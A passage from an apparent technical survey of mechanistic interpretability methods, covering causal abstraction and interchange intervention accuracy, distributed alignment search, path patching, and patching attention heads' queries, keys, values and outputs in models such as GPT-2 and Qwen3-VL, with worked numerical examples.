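3. For each group, choose a function that converts its values into a value of the simple variable. Together these functions form a map $\tau$ from states of $L$ to states of $H$, and a map $\omega$ from interventions on $L$ to interventions on $H$.
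4. Intervene on $L$, let it run, and simplify the result with $\tau$.
5. Simplify the intervention with $\omega$, perform it on $H$, and let $H$ run.
6. Compare the two results.

The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if the results agree for every intervention $i$ that the map covers:

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

In words, intervening and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then intervening.

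Geiger and colleagues prove that any such map breaks down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. For a module such as an attention head, treating the 768 coordinates of its output as one vector merges variables. This loses no information about the state, although the simple model can no longer describe a patch to a single coordinate. Saying that the vector "carries the name Mary" merges values, which introduces ambiguity because many vectors then count as the same.

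The earlier example of a site that holds two numbers, $(h_1, h_2)$, also illustrates the test. The simple model has one variable, the sum $S = h_1 + h_2$, and computes a yes or no answer from $S$. The later step reads the sum in one network and the difference $h_1 - h_2$ in another. Both networks output "yes" if that number is above 2. Suppose four prompts produce the states in the table, and a researcher patches each state into runs on all four prompts.

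| State patched in | Sum | Network that reads the sum | Network that reads the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 5 | 5, yes | 3, yes |
| (3, 2) | 5 | 5, yes | 1, no |
| (2, 3) | 5 | 5, yes | −1, no |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1, no | 1, no |

Patching (2, 3) into the network that reads the sum makes it output "yes". The simplified version of this patch is "set $S$ to 5", and the simple model, which outputs "yes" if $S$ is above 2, gives the same answer. The network and the simple model agree for all four states, so the sum is a legitimate variable here, and knowing $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately would not improve the prediction.

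With the other network, no rule for the simple model works. The simple model can give only one answer when $S$ is set to 5, but patching (4, 1) into the network produces "yes" and patching in (3, 2) produces "no".

Real networks rarely pass such a test perfectly, so researchers report the share of cases in which the two routes agree. This is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For $N$ prompts, with each serving in turn as the base $b$ that receives the patch and as the source $s$ that supplies it, it is

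$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{b,\,s} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the network's answer} = \text{the simple model's answer}\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise. The network that reads the sum has an IIA of 100%. For the other network, the best a simple model can do is always answer "no", which is right in 12 of the 16 cases, or 75%. That score looks good even though the network never uses the variable. Leaving out the prompt that produces (4, 1) would raise it to 100%. An IIA should therefore be compared with the score of a constant answer, and it holds only for the prompts tested.

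A small network that Geiger and colleagues use as an illustration shows how easily a natural label can fail. It finds the larger of two positive numbers by computing

$$y_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = x_1 + x_2$$

and adding up half of each. They simplify $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a single bit that records which input is larger, and the simple model outputs the input that the bit selects. On ordinary runs this is correct. But take (5, 3) as the base, with output 5, and (9, 1) as the source. The first number is larger in both, so the simple model predicts that patching $y_1$ and $y_2$ will change nothing. The source has $y_1 = 8$ and $y_2 = 0$, and the patched network outputs $(8 + 0 + 8)/2 = 8$. The later step uses the size of the gap between the numbers as well as its sign, and a single bit omits the size.

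### Searching for the variable

The test so far takes the grouping in step 2 as given. Early applications assigned each simple variable to its own set of neurons and tried many such sets. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can produce a false negative.

Their example is a network that decides whether two statements, $p$ and $q$, are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden units are approximately

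$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. The obvious hypothesis is that $h_1$ stores $p$ and $h_2$ stores $q$. To test this, take the base input where only $q$ is true and the source input where both are true. If $h_1$ stores $p$, copying it should make the network answer "true".

| Run | $(h_1, h_2)$ | Sum | Network's answer |
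|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | false |
| Source | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |
| Base with $h_1$ from the source | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | false |
| Base with the rotated coordinate from the source | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |

The hypothesis fails on this pair because copying the unit does not change the answer. But the network stores $p$ and $q$ separately, along directions rotated 20 degrees from its units. Rotating the two units' activations back by 20 degrees gives one coordinate equal to $p$ and another equal to $q$, and swapping the $p$ coordinate has exactly the predicted effect. The neuron-by-neuron hypothesis for $h_1$ is wrong on only this one of the 16 pairs of base and source, so its IIA of 94% would have given little warning of the problem.

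Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher supplies the simple model and chooses a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. The computer then repeats a cycle:

1. rotate the base and source activations into new coordinates;
2. swap the chosen coordinates;
3. rotate back and let the network finish its computation;
4. compare the answer with the simple model's, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that they agree more often.

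The search learns $W$ in the formula for subspace patches and leaves the network's own weights unchanged. The researcher sets the number of ones in $D$.

In one experiment, a network with three hidden layers received two pairs of objects and had to report whether the pairs matched, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The table gives the best IIA for the first layer under three hypotheses about what that layer holds. Guessing would score about 0.5.

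| Hypothesis | Distributed alignment search | Search over groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| The identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Someone who tested only the groups of neurons would have concluded that the network compares nothing in its first layer. The low score for the last hypothesis matters as much as the high ones because it shows that the search can fail. Location also mattered, since the best score for the two equalities in the third layer was 0.53.

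MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, compared the options more widely. Distributed alignment search did best at locating a given causal variable, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. This counts against the assumption that learned features are the natural grain, though the comparison is somewhat uneven because distributed alignment search receives the hypothesis as a training signal, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without it. Mueller and colleagues likewise argued in an earlier survey that the best unit depends on the goals of the study.

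### When too many descriptions pass

The test would be worthless if the search could always find something, and the second experiment by Geiger and colleagues gives reason to worry about this. They trained BERT, an older language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, as "a man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car". The simple model had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentence contains a negation. With 256 of layer 9's 768 dimensions assigned to each variable, the IIA was 100%.

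They then searched inside the dimensions that seemed to hold the relation between the words. These split almost perfectly into one part that identified the first word and another that identified the second, with an IIA of up to 0.98. So the layer stored the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. The same search in the equality network reached an IIA of only 0.51, so that layer had discarded the objects and kept the comparison.

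In an even simpler case, a layer merely copies two bits, $w$ and $x$, and a later layer answers whether they are equal. We can describe the copied state without loss by two other variables, $w$ itself and $e$, which is 1 if the bits are equal and 0 otherwise, because together they determine $x$. If the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 1), swapping only $e$ gives $e = 0$ and $w = 1$. This translates back to the bits (1, 0), and the network answers "unequal", as predicted. The same holds for every pair of base and source, so the IIA is 100%, even though the layer only copies the bits and the map from $(w, x)$ to $(e, w)$ does the comparison.

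"Equal or unequal" is still a good coarse variable for this layer by Woodward's test, because the answer depends only on whether the two bits are equal. So passing the test can show which differences at a site matter for the output without showing that the network has already computed the variable there.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map may be. In one experiment, their maps reached an IIA of 100% on the IOI task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

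One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, because a rotation cannot by itself compute whether two bits are equal. However, Geiger and colleagues defined their method for any invertible function and chose rotations partly because they are easier to compute with. Restricting the maps is therefore an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues' dilemma is that, without this assumption, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a higher score.

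Even a search limited to rotations can score above chance on a network that has not learned the task. Geiger and colleagues ran their search on networks with random weights that got the equality task right only half the time. The IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They took this as evidence that the search cannot create new behaviour from random structure, which is fair for small layers. The rise in large layers is a reason to report a score for a random network of the same size beside the main result. Testing on fresh inputs would also help, because their main scores come from the data on which they fitted the rotations. A direction with a high IIA may also work through a pathway that the network does not normally use, which is known as the subspace illusion.

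Even under strict rules, several explanations may pass the test. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from the algorithm did not single out one explanation either, because several algorithms could match one network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes the relation between algorithms and circuits as many-to-many.

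Whether the existence of another adequate description is a problem depends on the claim. It doesn't undermine the claim that the sum of two activations is enough to predict the output under a stated set of patches. In the two-number example, the full state passes whenever the sum does. It is a more serious problem for a claim to have found *the* algorithm of a network, since two algorithms that pass may predict different results for patches that nobody has tried. A natural next step is to find a patch for which their predictions differ and run it.

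*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* avoids part of the problem by testing whether two models share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. The method changes parts of each model that appear not to matter for the task, to produce variants that should work the same way. It then checks whether the activations of one model's variants can be distinguished from those of the other model. A score of 1 means that they cannot be distinguished.

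The paper tested this on transformers with six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the IOI task, models within the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average, but only 0.13 across the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The method still needs a reliable way to tell which parts do not matter, and that usually comes from patching. It also defines an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because a definition without one led to absurd results.

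### The grain as a hypothesis

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose that a study should test its choice of grain. Researchers usually begin with a favourite kind of object, such as a neuron, a head or a circuit. If their method returns a promising result there, they tend to assume that the network organises the behaviour at that level. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the object as an empirical hypothesis and also looking at adjacent levels. A researcher who finds a selective neuron can check whether the wider population would still support the computation without it, and one who finds a pattern across a population can check whether a few neurons would be enough.

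Part of the case for this view comes from neuroscience. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode a task's variables from a population of cells after excluding all the cells that were individually selective for them. A study restricted to single cells would have missed this. But proponents also cite work on image models in which changing single interpretable units did affect behaviour, so larger units are not always better.

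For head 9.9, the procedure would begin with the claim that the head's output moves the name. The finer neighbours are the head's attention pattern and its values, and the coarser neighbour is the whole group of heads that copy names, including the backups. The group is the better choice for finding out what the model needs to produce the name, because the backups take over when a researcher disables the name movers. The attention pattern may be better for finding out which position the head reads from on a given prompt.

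Hu and colleagues ask researchers to revisit their choice of level as they learn more and to check what stays the same when conditions change, though they do not ask for an exhaustive search of levels. In work they cite, a circuit's algorithm remained fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. Separately trained sparse autoencoders may also learn different individual features that span the same subspace. A claim about the subspace would then hold after retraining even though a claim about one feature might not.

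The proposal offers principles with supporting examples but no new experiment comparing grains. It also faces a practical limit that Rice describes for scientific modelling in general, the "tyranny of availability". Scientists choose variables from those their measurements and mathematical tools can handle, so they can usually claim only to have found the best of the available ones. In patching, the available sites are mostly those that software libraries make easy to overwrite. These have long included head outputs, and many studies have stopped there without trying the queries, the pattern or the values.

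## What patching a whole attention head shows, and what patching its operations shows

A head's output is an average of its values, weighted by its attention pattern, so patching the output and patching only the pattern can lead to different conclusions about the same head on the same two prompts. This can happen even when the head reads only two positions.

### A head with two positions

Let $a$ be the head's attention weight on position 1, which leaves $1-a$ for position 2. If the two positions hold the values $v_1$ and $v_2$, the head's output is

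$$h = a\,v_1 + (1-a)\,v_2$$

The score is $h$, and every patch copies clean values into the corrupted run. The table covers two pairs of runs. In the swap example, the positions exchange their contents and the attention moves with them. In the joint example, the corrupted run has nothing at position 1 and the head does not attend there.

| Copied from the clean run | Swap example: $(a, v_1, v_2)$ | $h$ | Joint example: $(a, v_1, v_2)$ | $h$ |
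|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (clean run) | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Nothing (corrupted run) | (0, −1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Output only | (0, −1, 1), overwritten | 1 | (0, 0, 0), overwritten | 1 |
| Attention only | (1, −1, 1) | −1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Values only | (0, 1, −1) | −1 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Attention and values | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

In the swap example, patching the output changes nothing, while patching the attention alone or the values alone changes the score by −2. Two IOI sentences could produce this pattern, with 1 standing for "Mary" and −1 for "John". One begins "When Mary and John went to the store", the other "When John and Mary went to the store", and both continue "John gave a drink to". An idealised name mover head attends to "Mary" in both sentences and outputs that name. If it takes its attention from one sentence and its values from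 the other, it reads "John", because the names have swapped positions. The unpatched runs have the same score, so calculating the rescaled recovery would require dividing by zero, and a researcher has to report the raw change.

The joint example gives the opposite result. Patching the head's output raises the score from 0 to 1, but patching either operation alone has no effect. If only the attention is restored, the head attends to position 1, but the value there contributes nothing. If only the value is restored, the head does not attend to it. Heimersheim and Nanda described this kind of circuit, in which two components are both necessary, and here both are inside a single head.

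Noising makes both operations in the joint example look necessary. Patching corrupted attention into the clean run gives (0, 1, 0), and patching in corrupted values gives (1, 0, 0), so either patch lowers the score from 1 to 0. Denoising produced the same two mixed states, but it showed no gain because the score was measured against the corrupted run's 0. Noising shows a complete loss because the baseline is the clean run's 1.

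As a rule of thumb, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse sites, such as the residual stream, and then moving to finer ones. A researcher who patches operations only inside the heads whose outputs had an effect will never look inside the head in the swap example. But a researcher who patches single operations from the start, and only by denoising, will dismiss both operations in the joint example.

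### What the two prompts leave unchanged

Patching an operation can have an effect only if its value differs between the two runs. This explains why copying the output of head 9.9 moved the answer towards "Mary" and copying its values did not. The clean and corrupted sentences were identical up to "store," and differed only in the name that followed. GPT-2 computes each position from that position and earlier ones, so everything it computes over the first clause is the same in both runs. That includes the values at "Mary" and "John", where a name mover head mostly attends, so copying those values changes nothing. The small remaining effect can come only from positions after the comma, which receive little of the head's attention.

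The null result was therefore almost certain before anyone ran the patch, and it doesn't show that the values are unimportant. Suppose the corrupted sentence is instead "When Anna and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Now the values at the first name differ, but the repeated name and its position stay the same, so the head should attend to the same place in both runs. Patching the values should change the answer from "Anna" to "Mary", and patching the attention pattern should have very little effect. Patching the head's output would work with either pair of sentences because it carries over any difference in the output, whichever operation produced it. For the same reason, it doesn't reveal which operation was responsible.

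In AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat a head's queries, keys, values and output as separate sites. Queries can have negligible effects merely because the prompts do not change them, so they include the output as well.

### Following a signal along one path

Patching an operation inside a head shows whether that operation matters, but not which earlier component changed it. Path patching can answer that. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of paths through a network. Their running example has two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input:

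$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times on the right, once for each path to the output. They give each appearance its own label:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four labels have the same value, this is the original network. To test whether $f_1$ uses what $f_0$ computed, a researcher changes only $x_3$. For example, suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ triples its input, the original input is 1 and the replacement is 0. On the original input, the network outputs 12. Replacing the whole output of $f_0$ lowers this to 4. Changing only the path through $f_1$ lowers it to 6, and changing only the direct path lowers it to 10. Most of the effect of $f_0$ therefore passes through $f_1$, which replacing the whole output could not show.

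A path can also end at a head's queries, keys or values, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues could use the method to test a standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head helps to predict "athan". On the simplest account, the head's query represents the current token "N", its key at "athan" represents that the previous token was "N", and its value there represents "athan".

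One experiment tested each input to the induction heads separately in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. For each input, it kept only the paths that the simple account includes and ran the other paths on unrelated text. Each account's score is the share of the heads' effect on the model's prediction error that it explains. A score of 0% means the account does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant.

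| Input to the induction heads | Simplest account | After adding paths through first-layer heads |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Queries | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Keys | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three at once | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The added paths let first-layer heads pass on information about the token at their own position or, for the keys, the token before it. These paths greatly improved the accounts of the values and queries but hardly changed the account of the keys, which suggests that the keys also depend on text further back. These results do not overturn the claim that these heads continue repeated sequences, but a score for the heads as a whole would not have shown that the account of their keys needed the most improvement.

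### Queries in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues used an earlier form of path patching to find out what makes the name mover heads attend to the right name. For every earlier head, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run GPT-2 small on an IOI sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store the heads' outputs from both.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with the chosen head's output from the other version. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLPs respond.
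3. Record the queries that the name mover heads compute in this run.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more, overwrite only those queries with the recorded ones, and let the rest of the network compute as usual.
5. Measure the drop in the logit difference.

Patching the four S-inhibition heads caused a large drop. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name mover heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

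Patching the whole output of head 8.6, one of the four, could have shown that the answer depends on that head, but not whether the head acts directly on the logits or through later heads' queries, keys or values. The finding that it redirects other heads therefore depends on the finer experiment.

The experiment did not compare the queries with the keys and values, though. Wang and colleagues left those out for reasons that are plausible but do not come from patching. They left out the values because the name mover heads seemed simply to copy their input. In a separate test, the token a name mover head read was among the five its output favoured most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They left out the keys because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before there is much task-specific information to store.

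For the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues patched all three inputs (queries, keys and values). The values mattered most, and the queries had no significant direct effect. So these heads receive their information through their own values and influence other heads through those heads' queries. To find out what the information is, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the earlier heads that supply it, using sentences in which the position of the first "John" had changed. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads had. Changing the name but not its position reduced it by less than 8% as much. The earlier heads therefore mainly pass on the repeated name's position, not which name it is.

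Some versions of path patching cannot detect a mechanism like this. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) traces attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B while ignoring any change that a patch causes in attention patterns. This is suitable for measuring what attention layers contribute to the prediction when the patterns are held fixed. In the IOI circuit, the same method would miss the main effect of the S-inhibition heads, which is to change the attention patterns of later heads.

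### When gradients miss the queries and keys

Some apparent disagreements between a head and its operations come from attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut. Its appeal is speed: exact patching needs a separate run for every site, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron sites for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model. For a site $n$, the estimated effect of noising is

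$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n_{\text{corr}} - n_{\text{clean}}\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the score and the gradient comes from the clean run. In other words, the method assumes that the score keeps changing at the rate it has at the starting point.

Attention weights often violate this assumption. When only one key varies, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and almost flat near 0 and 1, where the weight is called saturated. Suppose the query-key score, measured relative to the alternatives, is 8 in the clean run and −8 in the corrupted run. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.0003, so the head stops attending to that position. But the curve's slope at the clean score is only 0.00034, so the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.005, which is too small by a factor of about 190.

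Kramár and colleagues found many errors of this kind in Pythia-12B, an open language model, on a pair of prompts about the countries of Barcelona and Beijing. Attribution patching ranked many queries and keys far below their true positions, often when the exact patch changed an attention weight substantially. To correct this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra runs of the model and removed many of the errors. They also describe a separate problem, in which a site's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so a small error in either makes the whole effect seem to disappear.

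If a head's output has a large effect and its queries have almost none, the head might therefore be like the one in the joint example, or it might be saturated, so that attribution patching underestimates the effect of its queries. An exact patch on the queries will distinguish the two cases.

Saturation can also make an exact effect small. If the score falls only from 8 to 4, the weight is still 0.98, so the query patch changes little. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after the score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. Directions found by training can produce such a change where swapping an entire activation vector does not. In the paper's measurements, swaps of the entire vector kept 90% of their effect when the attention weights were frozen. Redirected attention was therefore a minor route there,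 although it is the main route from the S-inhibition heads to the answer.

### Experiments that patch queries, keys and values separately

Several recent studies look for a pattern that *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes. In its terms, a pointer at the current token forms the query, a matching address at an earlier token forms the key, and the head retrieves a payload stored beside the address. If a head works this way, patching its query should change which token it attends to without copying the payload it retrieved in the other run.

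Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, designed prompts for which each kind of information leads to a different answer. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. Each image is a strip of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside. Suppose the question is "What is the letter inside the heart?" in the run that supplies the patch, and "What is the letter inside the star?" in the run that receives it. The two images contain the same shapes in different orders, with different letters. The patches in this table replace values at the word that names the shape.

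| Part patched | Heads | Letter that the model then gave | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 8 | The one inside the receiving image's own heart | 81.0% |
| Keys of the image | 8 | The one in the panel where the other image has its star | 83.1% |
| Queries and keys of the image | 10 | The one in the panel where the other image has its heart | 95.0% |
| Outputs | 16 | The one in the panel where the other image has its heart | 85.9% |
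| Values of the image | 16 | The original answer, unchanged | 95.4% |

The queries carry the requested shape, the keys carry the layout of the image, and together they determine a location. Patching the outputs transfers only the resulting location, so that result alone does not establish whether these heads compute the location or pass on one that an earlier component computed. Patching the queries moved the answer to the other run's location in only 8.1% of cases, which is evidence against the second possibility.

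A researcher who counted only moves to the other run's location would have seen little effect from patching the queries alone and a 95.0% success rate from patching the queries and keys together, a result close to the joint example. Gandikota and colleagues could see what each operation did because they had assigned a different answer to each partial change.

In one of their supporting results, the effect of patching the image values of the ten query and key heads depended on whether the queries and keys were patched too. When they patched only the values, 96.8% of the answers stayed the same. When they patched the values together with the queries and keys, the location moved in 82.6% of cases, compared with 95.0% when they patched only the queries and keys. The finer patch therefore transferred the location more reliably than a patch on everything those heads read from the image.

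The values did matter for another group of 32 heads, which read the letter from the chosen panel. Patching these heads' image values made the model give the other image's letter from the original location in 93.7% of cases. Patching their queries moved the answer to the other location in 74.0% of cases. Values therefore matter for some heads and not for others, even within the same model and task.

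The clearest contrast between patching a pattern and patching an output comes from *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), which studies Ouro, a language model that runs the same layers several times. The task uses pairs of graphs, each with its own correct answer. When the researchers copied the attention pattern of sixteen heads from one run into the other, the model gave the answer found by following that pattern through the receiving run's graph in 182 of 256 cases, and never gave the other run's answer. When they copied the heads' outputs instead, the model gave the pattern-following answer in 7 cases and the other run's answer in 240. Copying outputs from matched neighbouring heads produced neither answer in any case.

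*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports a similar result for prompts about which object is in which box. Patching only the attention patterns of a group of heads raised the logit of the object at the newly selected position by 6.79. But what heads write can matter more than where they attend. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares patches on each in selected heads. Patching what the heads write did better in three test conditions, scoring 0.88 against 0.35 in one of them. In a fourth condition, both kinds of patch had substantial effects.

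Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, searched for heads by patching queries from the start. They asked Llama-70B questions such as which item in a list is a fruit, then replaced the queries of 79 heads, under 2% of the total, with queries from a prompt about a different list and category. In 86.3% of cases, the model chose the item in the original list that belonged to the other prompt's category. The patch still worked in 80% of cases when the other prompt's list had no item in the category it asked for, and so no answer that an output patch could have copied. The same query patch succeeded only 0.2% of the time on 79 function vector heads, which earlier researchers had identified as carrying a portable representation of a task. This shows that a head's importance under one kind of patch is a poor guide to its importance under another,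 but it doesn't refute the earlier finding, since those heads had a different function.

The result of patching queries depends on whether the question comes before or after the list. If it comes before, the success rate drops to nearly zero, although the model can still answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that in this case the model checks each item as it processes it and stores a mark on the ones that fit the question. These marks are already in place by the end of the prompt, so patching in a new query there has little effect.

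In most of these experiments, the finer patches changed the explanation of what the heads do more than they changed which heads matter. Gandikota and colleagues searched all 1,152 heads of their model separately by query, key and output. Eight of the ten heads they selected by query or key were also among the sixteen they selected by output. But they selected heads by effect size, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did, so neither study can show how often heads like the one in the swap example occur.

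### How the four views read these cases

On the site view, each number above correctly measures the effect of a different intervention. In the swap example, replacing the head's output leaves the answer unchanged, but it would be wrong to conclude that the head did the same thing in both runs. The site view also implies a way to check the code. Patching the pattern and all the values used at one position must have the same effect as patching the output there, because nothing else enters that output. If the results differ, the code has overwritten something else as well. For example, a value vector feeds the head's output at every later position, so overwriting it for the whole run changes many outputs.

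In the swap example, "intervening on the head" could mean any of three interventions, with effects of 0, −2 and −2, which those who regard module-level claims as ambiguous can cite as evidence. But the head's output is not ambiguous with respect to the answer, because both combinations of attention and values that produce an output of 1 have the same effect on later layers. Similarly, both mixtures of cholesterol had the same effect on heart disease when only the total mattered. Examining the operations inside the head shows that "the head" was too vague a description of the intervention, but it gives no reason to stop using the output as a variable.

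An output patch brings in clean content along with the effect of clean attention, but it leaves the corrupted attention pattern in place, so strictly it is not an intervention on the pattern. The finer patches are more clearly fat-handed, because attention weights sum to 1 and raising one lowers the others. In the swap example, patching the attention changes the score by −2, half from reading position 1 and half from no longer reading position 2. A program could set the weight on position 1 to 1 while leaving the weight on position 2 at 1, and the score would then change by only −1. The network never produces such weights, so this result measures the contribution of reading position 1 rather than anything the model would do.

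Shared keys cause a similar problem. In Qwen3-VL-8B, each group of four heads shares keys and values, so overwriting a key to study one head would also change it for the other three. Gandikota and colleagues avoided this by recomputing the attention scores of one head at a time.

If the right level of detail has to be found by testing, it depends on what one wants to predict. Once a head's output is fixed, its attention pattern and values make no difference to any later layer, so Woodward's conditional irrelevance holds by construction. The output is therefore enough for predicting what happens after the head, but not for explaining how the head produced it or for predicting what the head will do when a new prompt combines an old request with a new layout. For those purposes, Gandikota and colleagues' two variables, request and layout, passed a test that a single "location" variable would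 have failed.

Their design could be carried over to the name mover heads of the IOI circuit. Let the receiving sentence be "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" and the source sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". If the heads copy whatever they attend to, each patch should promote a different name:

| Patched into the name mover heads | Name it should promote |
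|---|---|
| Nothing | Anna |
| Output | John |
| Attention pattern | Tom |
| Values | Mary |
| Pattern and values | John |

It would be best to compare the logits of all four names, since other heads may continue to promote "Anna". The site view is compatible with any outcome, as long as the output patch agrees with the patch on pattern and values together. The other three views would each need a further step:

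- To test for ambiguity, repeat the output patch with many source sentences whose answer is "John", including some that mention John first. If the effect varies, "the output carries the name John" is too coarse a description.
- To test for fat-handedness, repeat the pattern patch but keep the original weight on "Anna". The change in the result shows how much of the effect came from no longer reading that name.
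- To test the grain, count how often all the predictions in the table are correct, and compare this with a simpler model in which the heads merely pass on a finished answer. That model has no way to predict "Tom" or "Mary".

The result of patching the queries instead of the pattern would depend on what the queries make the heads avoid. If it is the position of the repeated name, the heads should still promote "Tom". If it is the name "Mary" wherever it appears, the patch should have little effect, because the receiving sentence does not contain that name. Wang and colleagues found that position matters more than the name, so "Tom" is the more likely result.

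## Whether the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole

The effects of patching each part of a module separately do not always add up to the effect of patching the whole module. In the attention head with two positions, for example, restoring the attention or the values alone had no effect, but restoring both recovered the answer. Researchers have measured the gap between the summed effects and the whole effect when the parts are layers of a network and when they are heads of a circuit.

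### Windows of layers

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts. They gave it 1,000 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the model's representation of the subject. This lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. They then restored clean values at one site at a time, a form of denoising they called causal tracing.

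Restoring the residual stream after a single layer, at the last token of the subject, raised the probability by up to 8.7 percentage points on average, but restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had "generally negligible effects". The residual stream is a running total of the outputs of all earlier layers, and an MLP's output is only one term in that total. Meng and colleagues took this as a sign that the information builds up over many layers, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at once. The best window of MLPs, centred on layer 17, raised the probability to 15.0%. They concluded from such results that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

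Other researchers adopted the windows. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) uses five layers by default and explains that the score plotted at one layer describes the whole window around it. With a ten-layer window, a peak at layer 17 is therefore a finding about layers 13 to 22 together.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether the effect of restoring a window of layers equals the sum of its layers' separate effects. They restored each MLP in GPT-2 XL separately, added up the effects within each window, and compared the highest sum with the highest effect of restoring a whole window at once. The highest joint effect was 1.40 times the highest sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. These figures come from Meng and colleagues' set-up, which corrupts the prompt with random noise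 and uses probability as the score. With other scores and other ways of corrupting the prompt, the highest joint effect was typically still at least 20% above the highest sum.

Zhang and Nanda offer two possible explanations. If only one layer is restored, the other layers in the window still pass on corrupted information, which a joint patch overwrites. Alternatively, several layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone.

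The choice of score could also account for part of the gap. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 10%, and restoring each of five layers adds 0.2 to its log-odds, regardless of the other layers. Restoring one layer raises the probability by 1.95 percentage points, so the five separate effects sum to 9.7 points. Restoring all five together raises it by 13.2 points, about 1.35 times as much, even though the layers' effects on the log-odds are additive. This cannot be the full explanation, because the gap also appeared with the logit difference.

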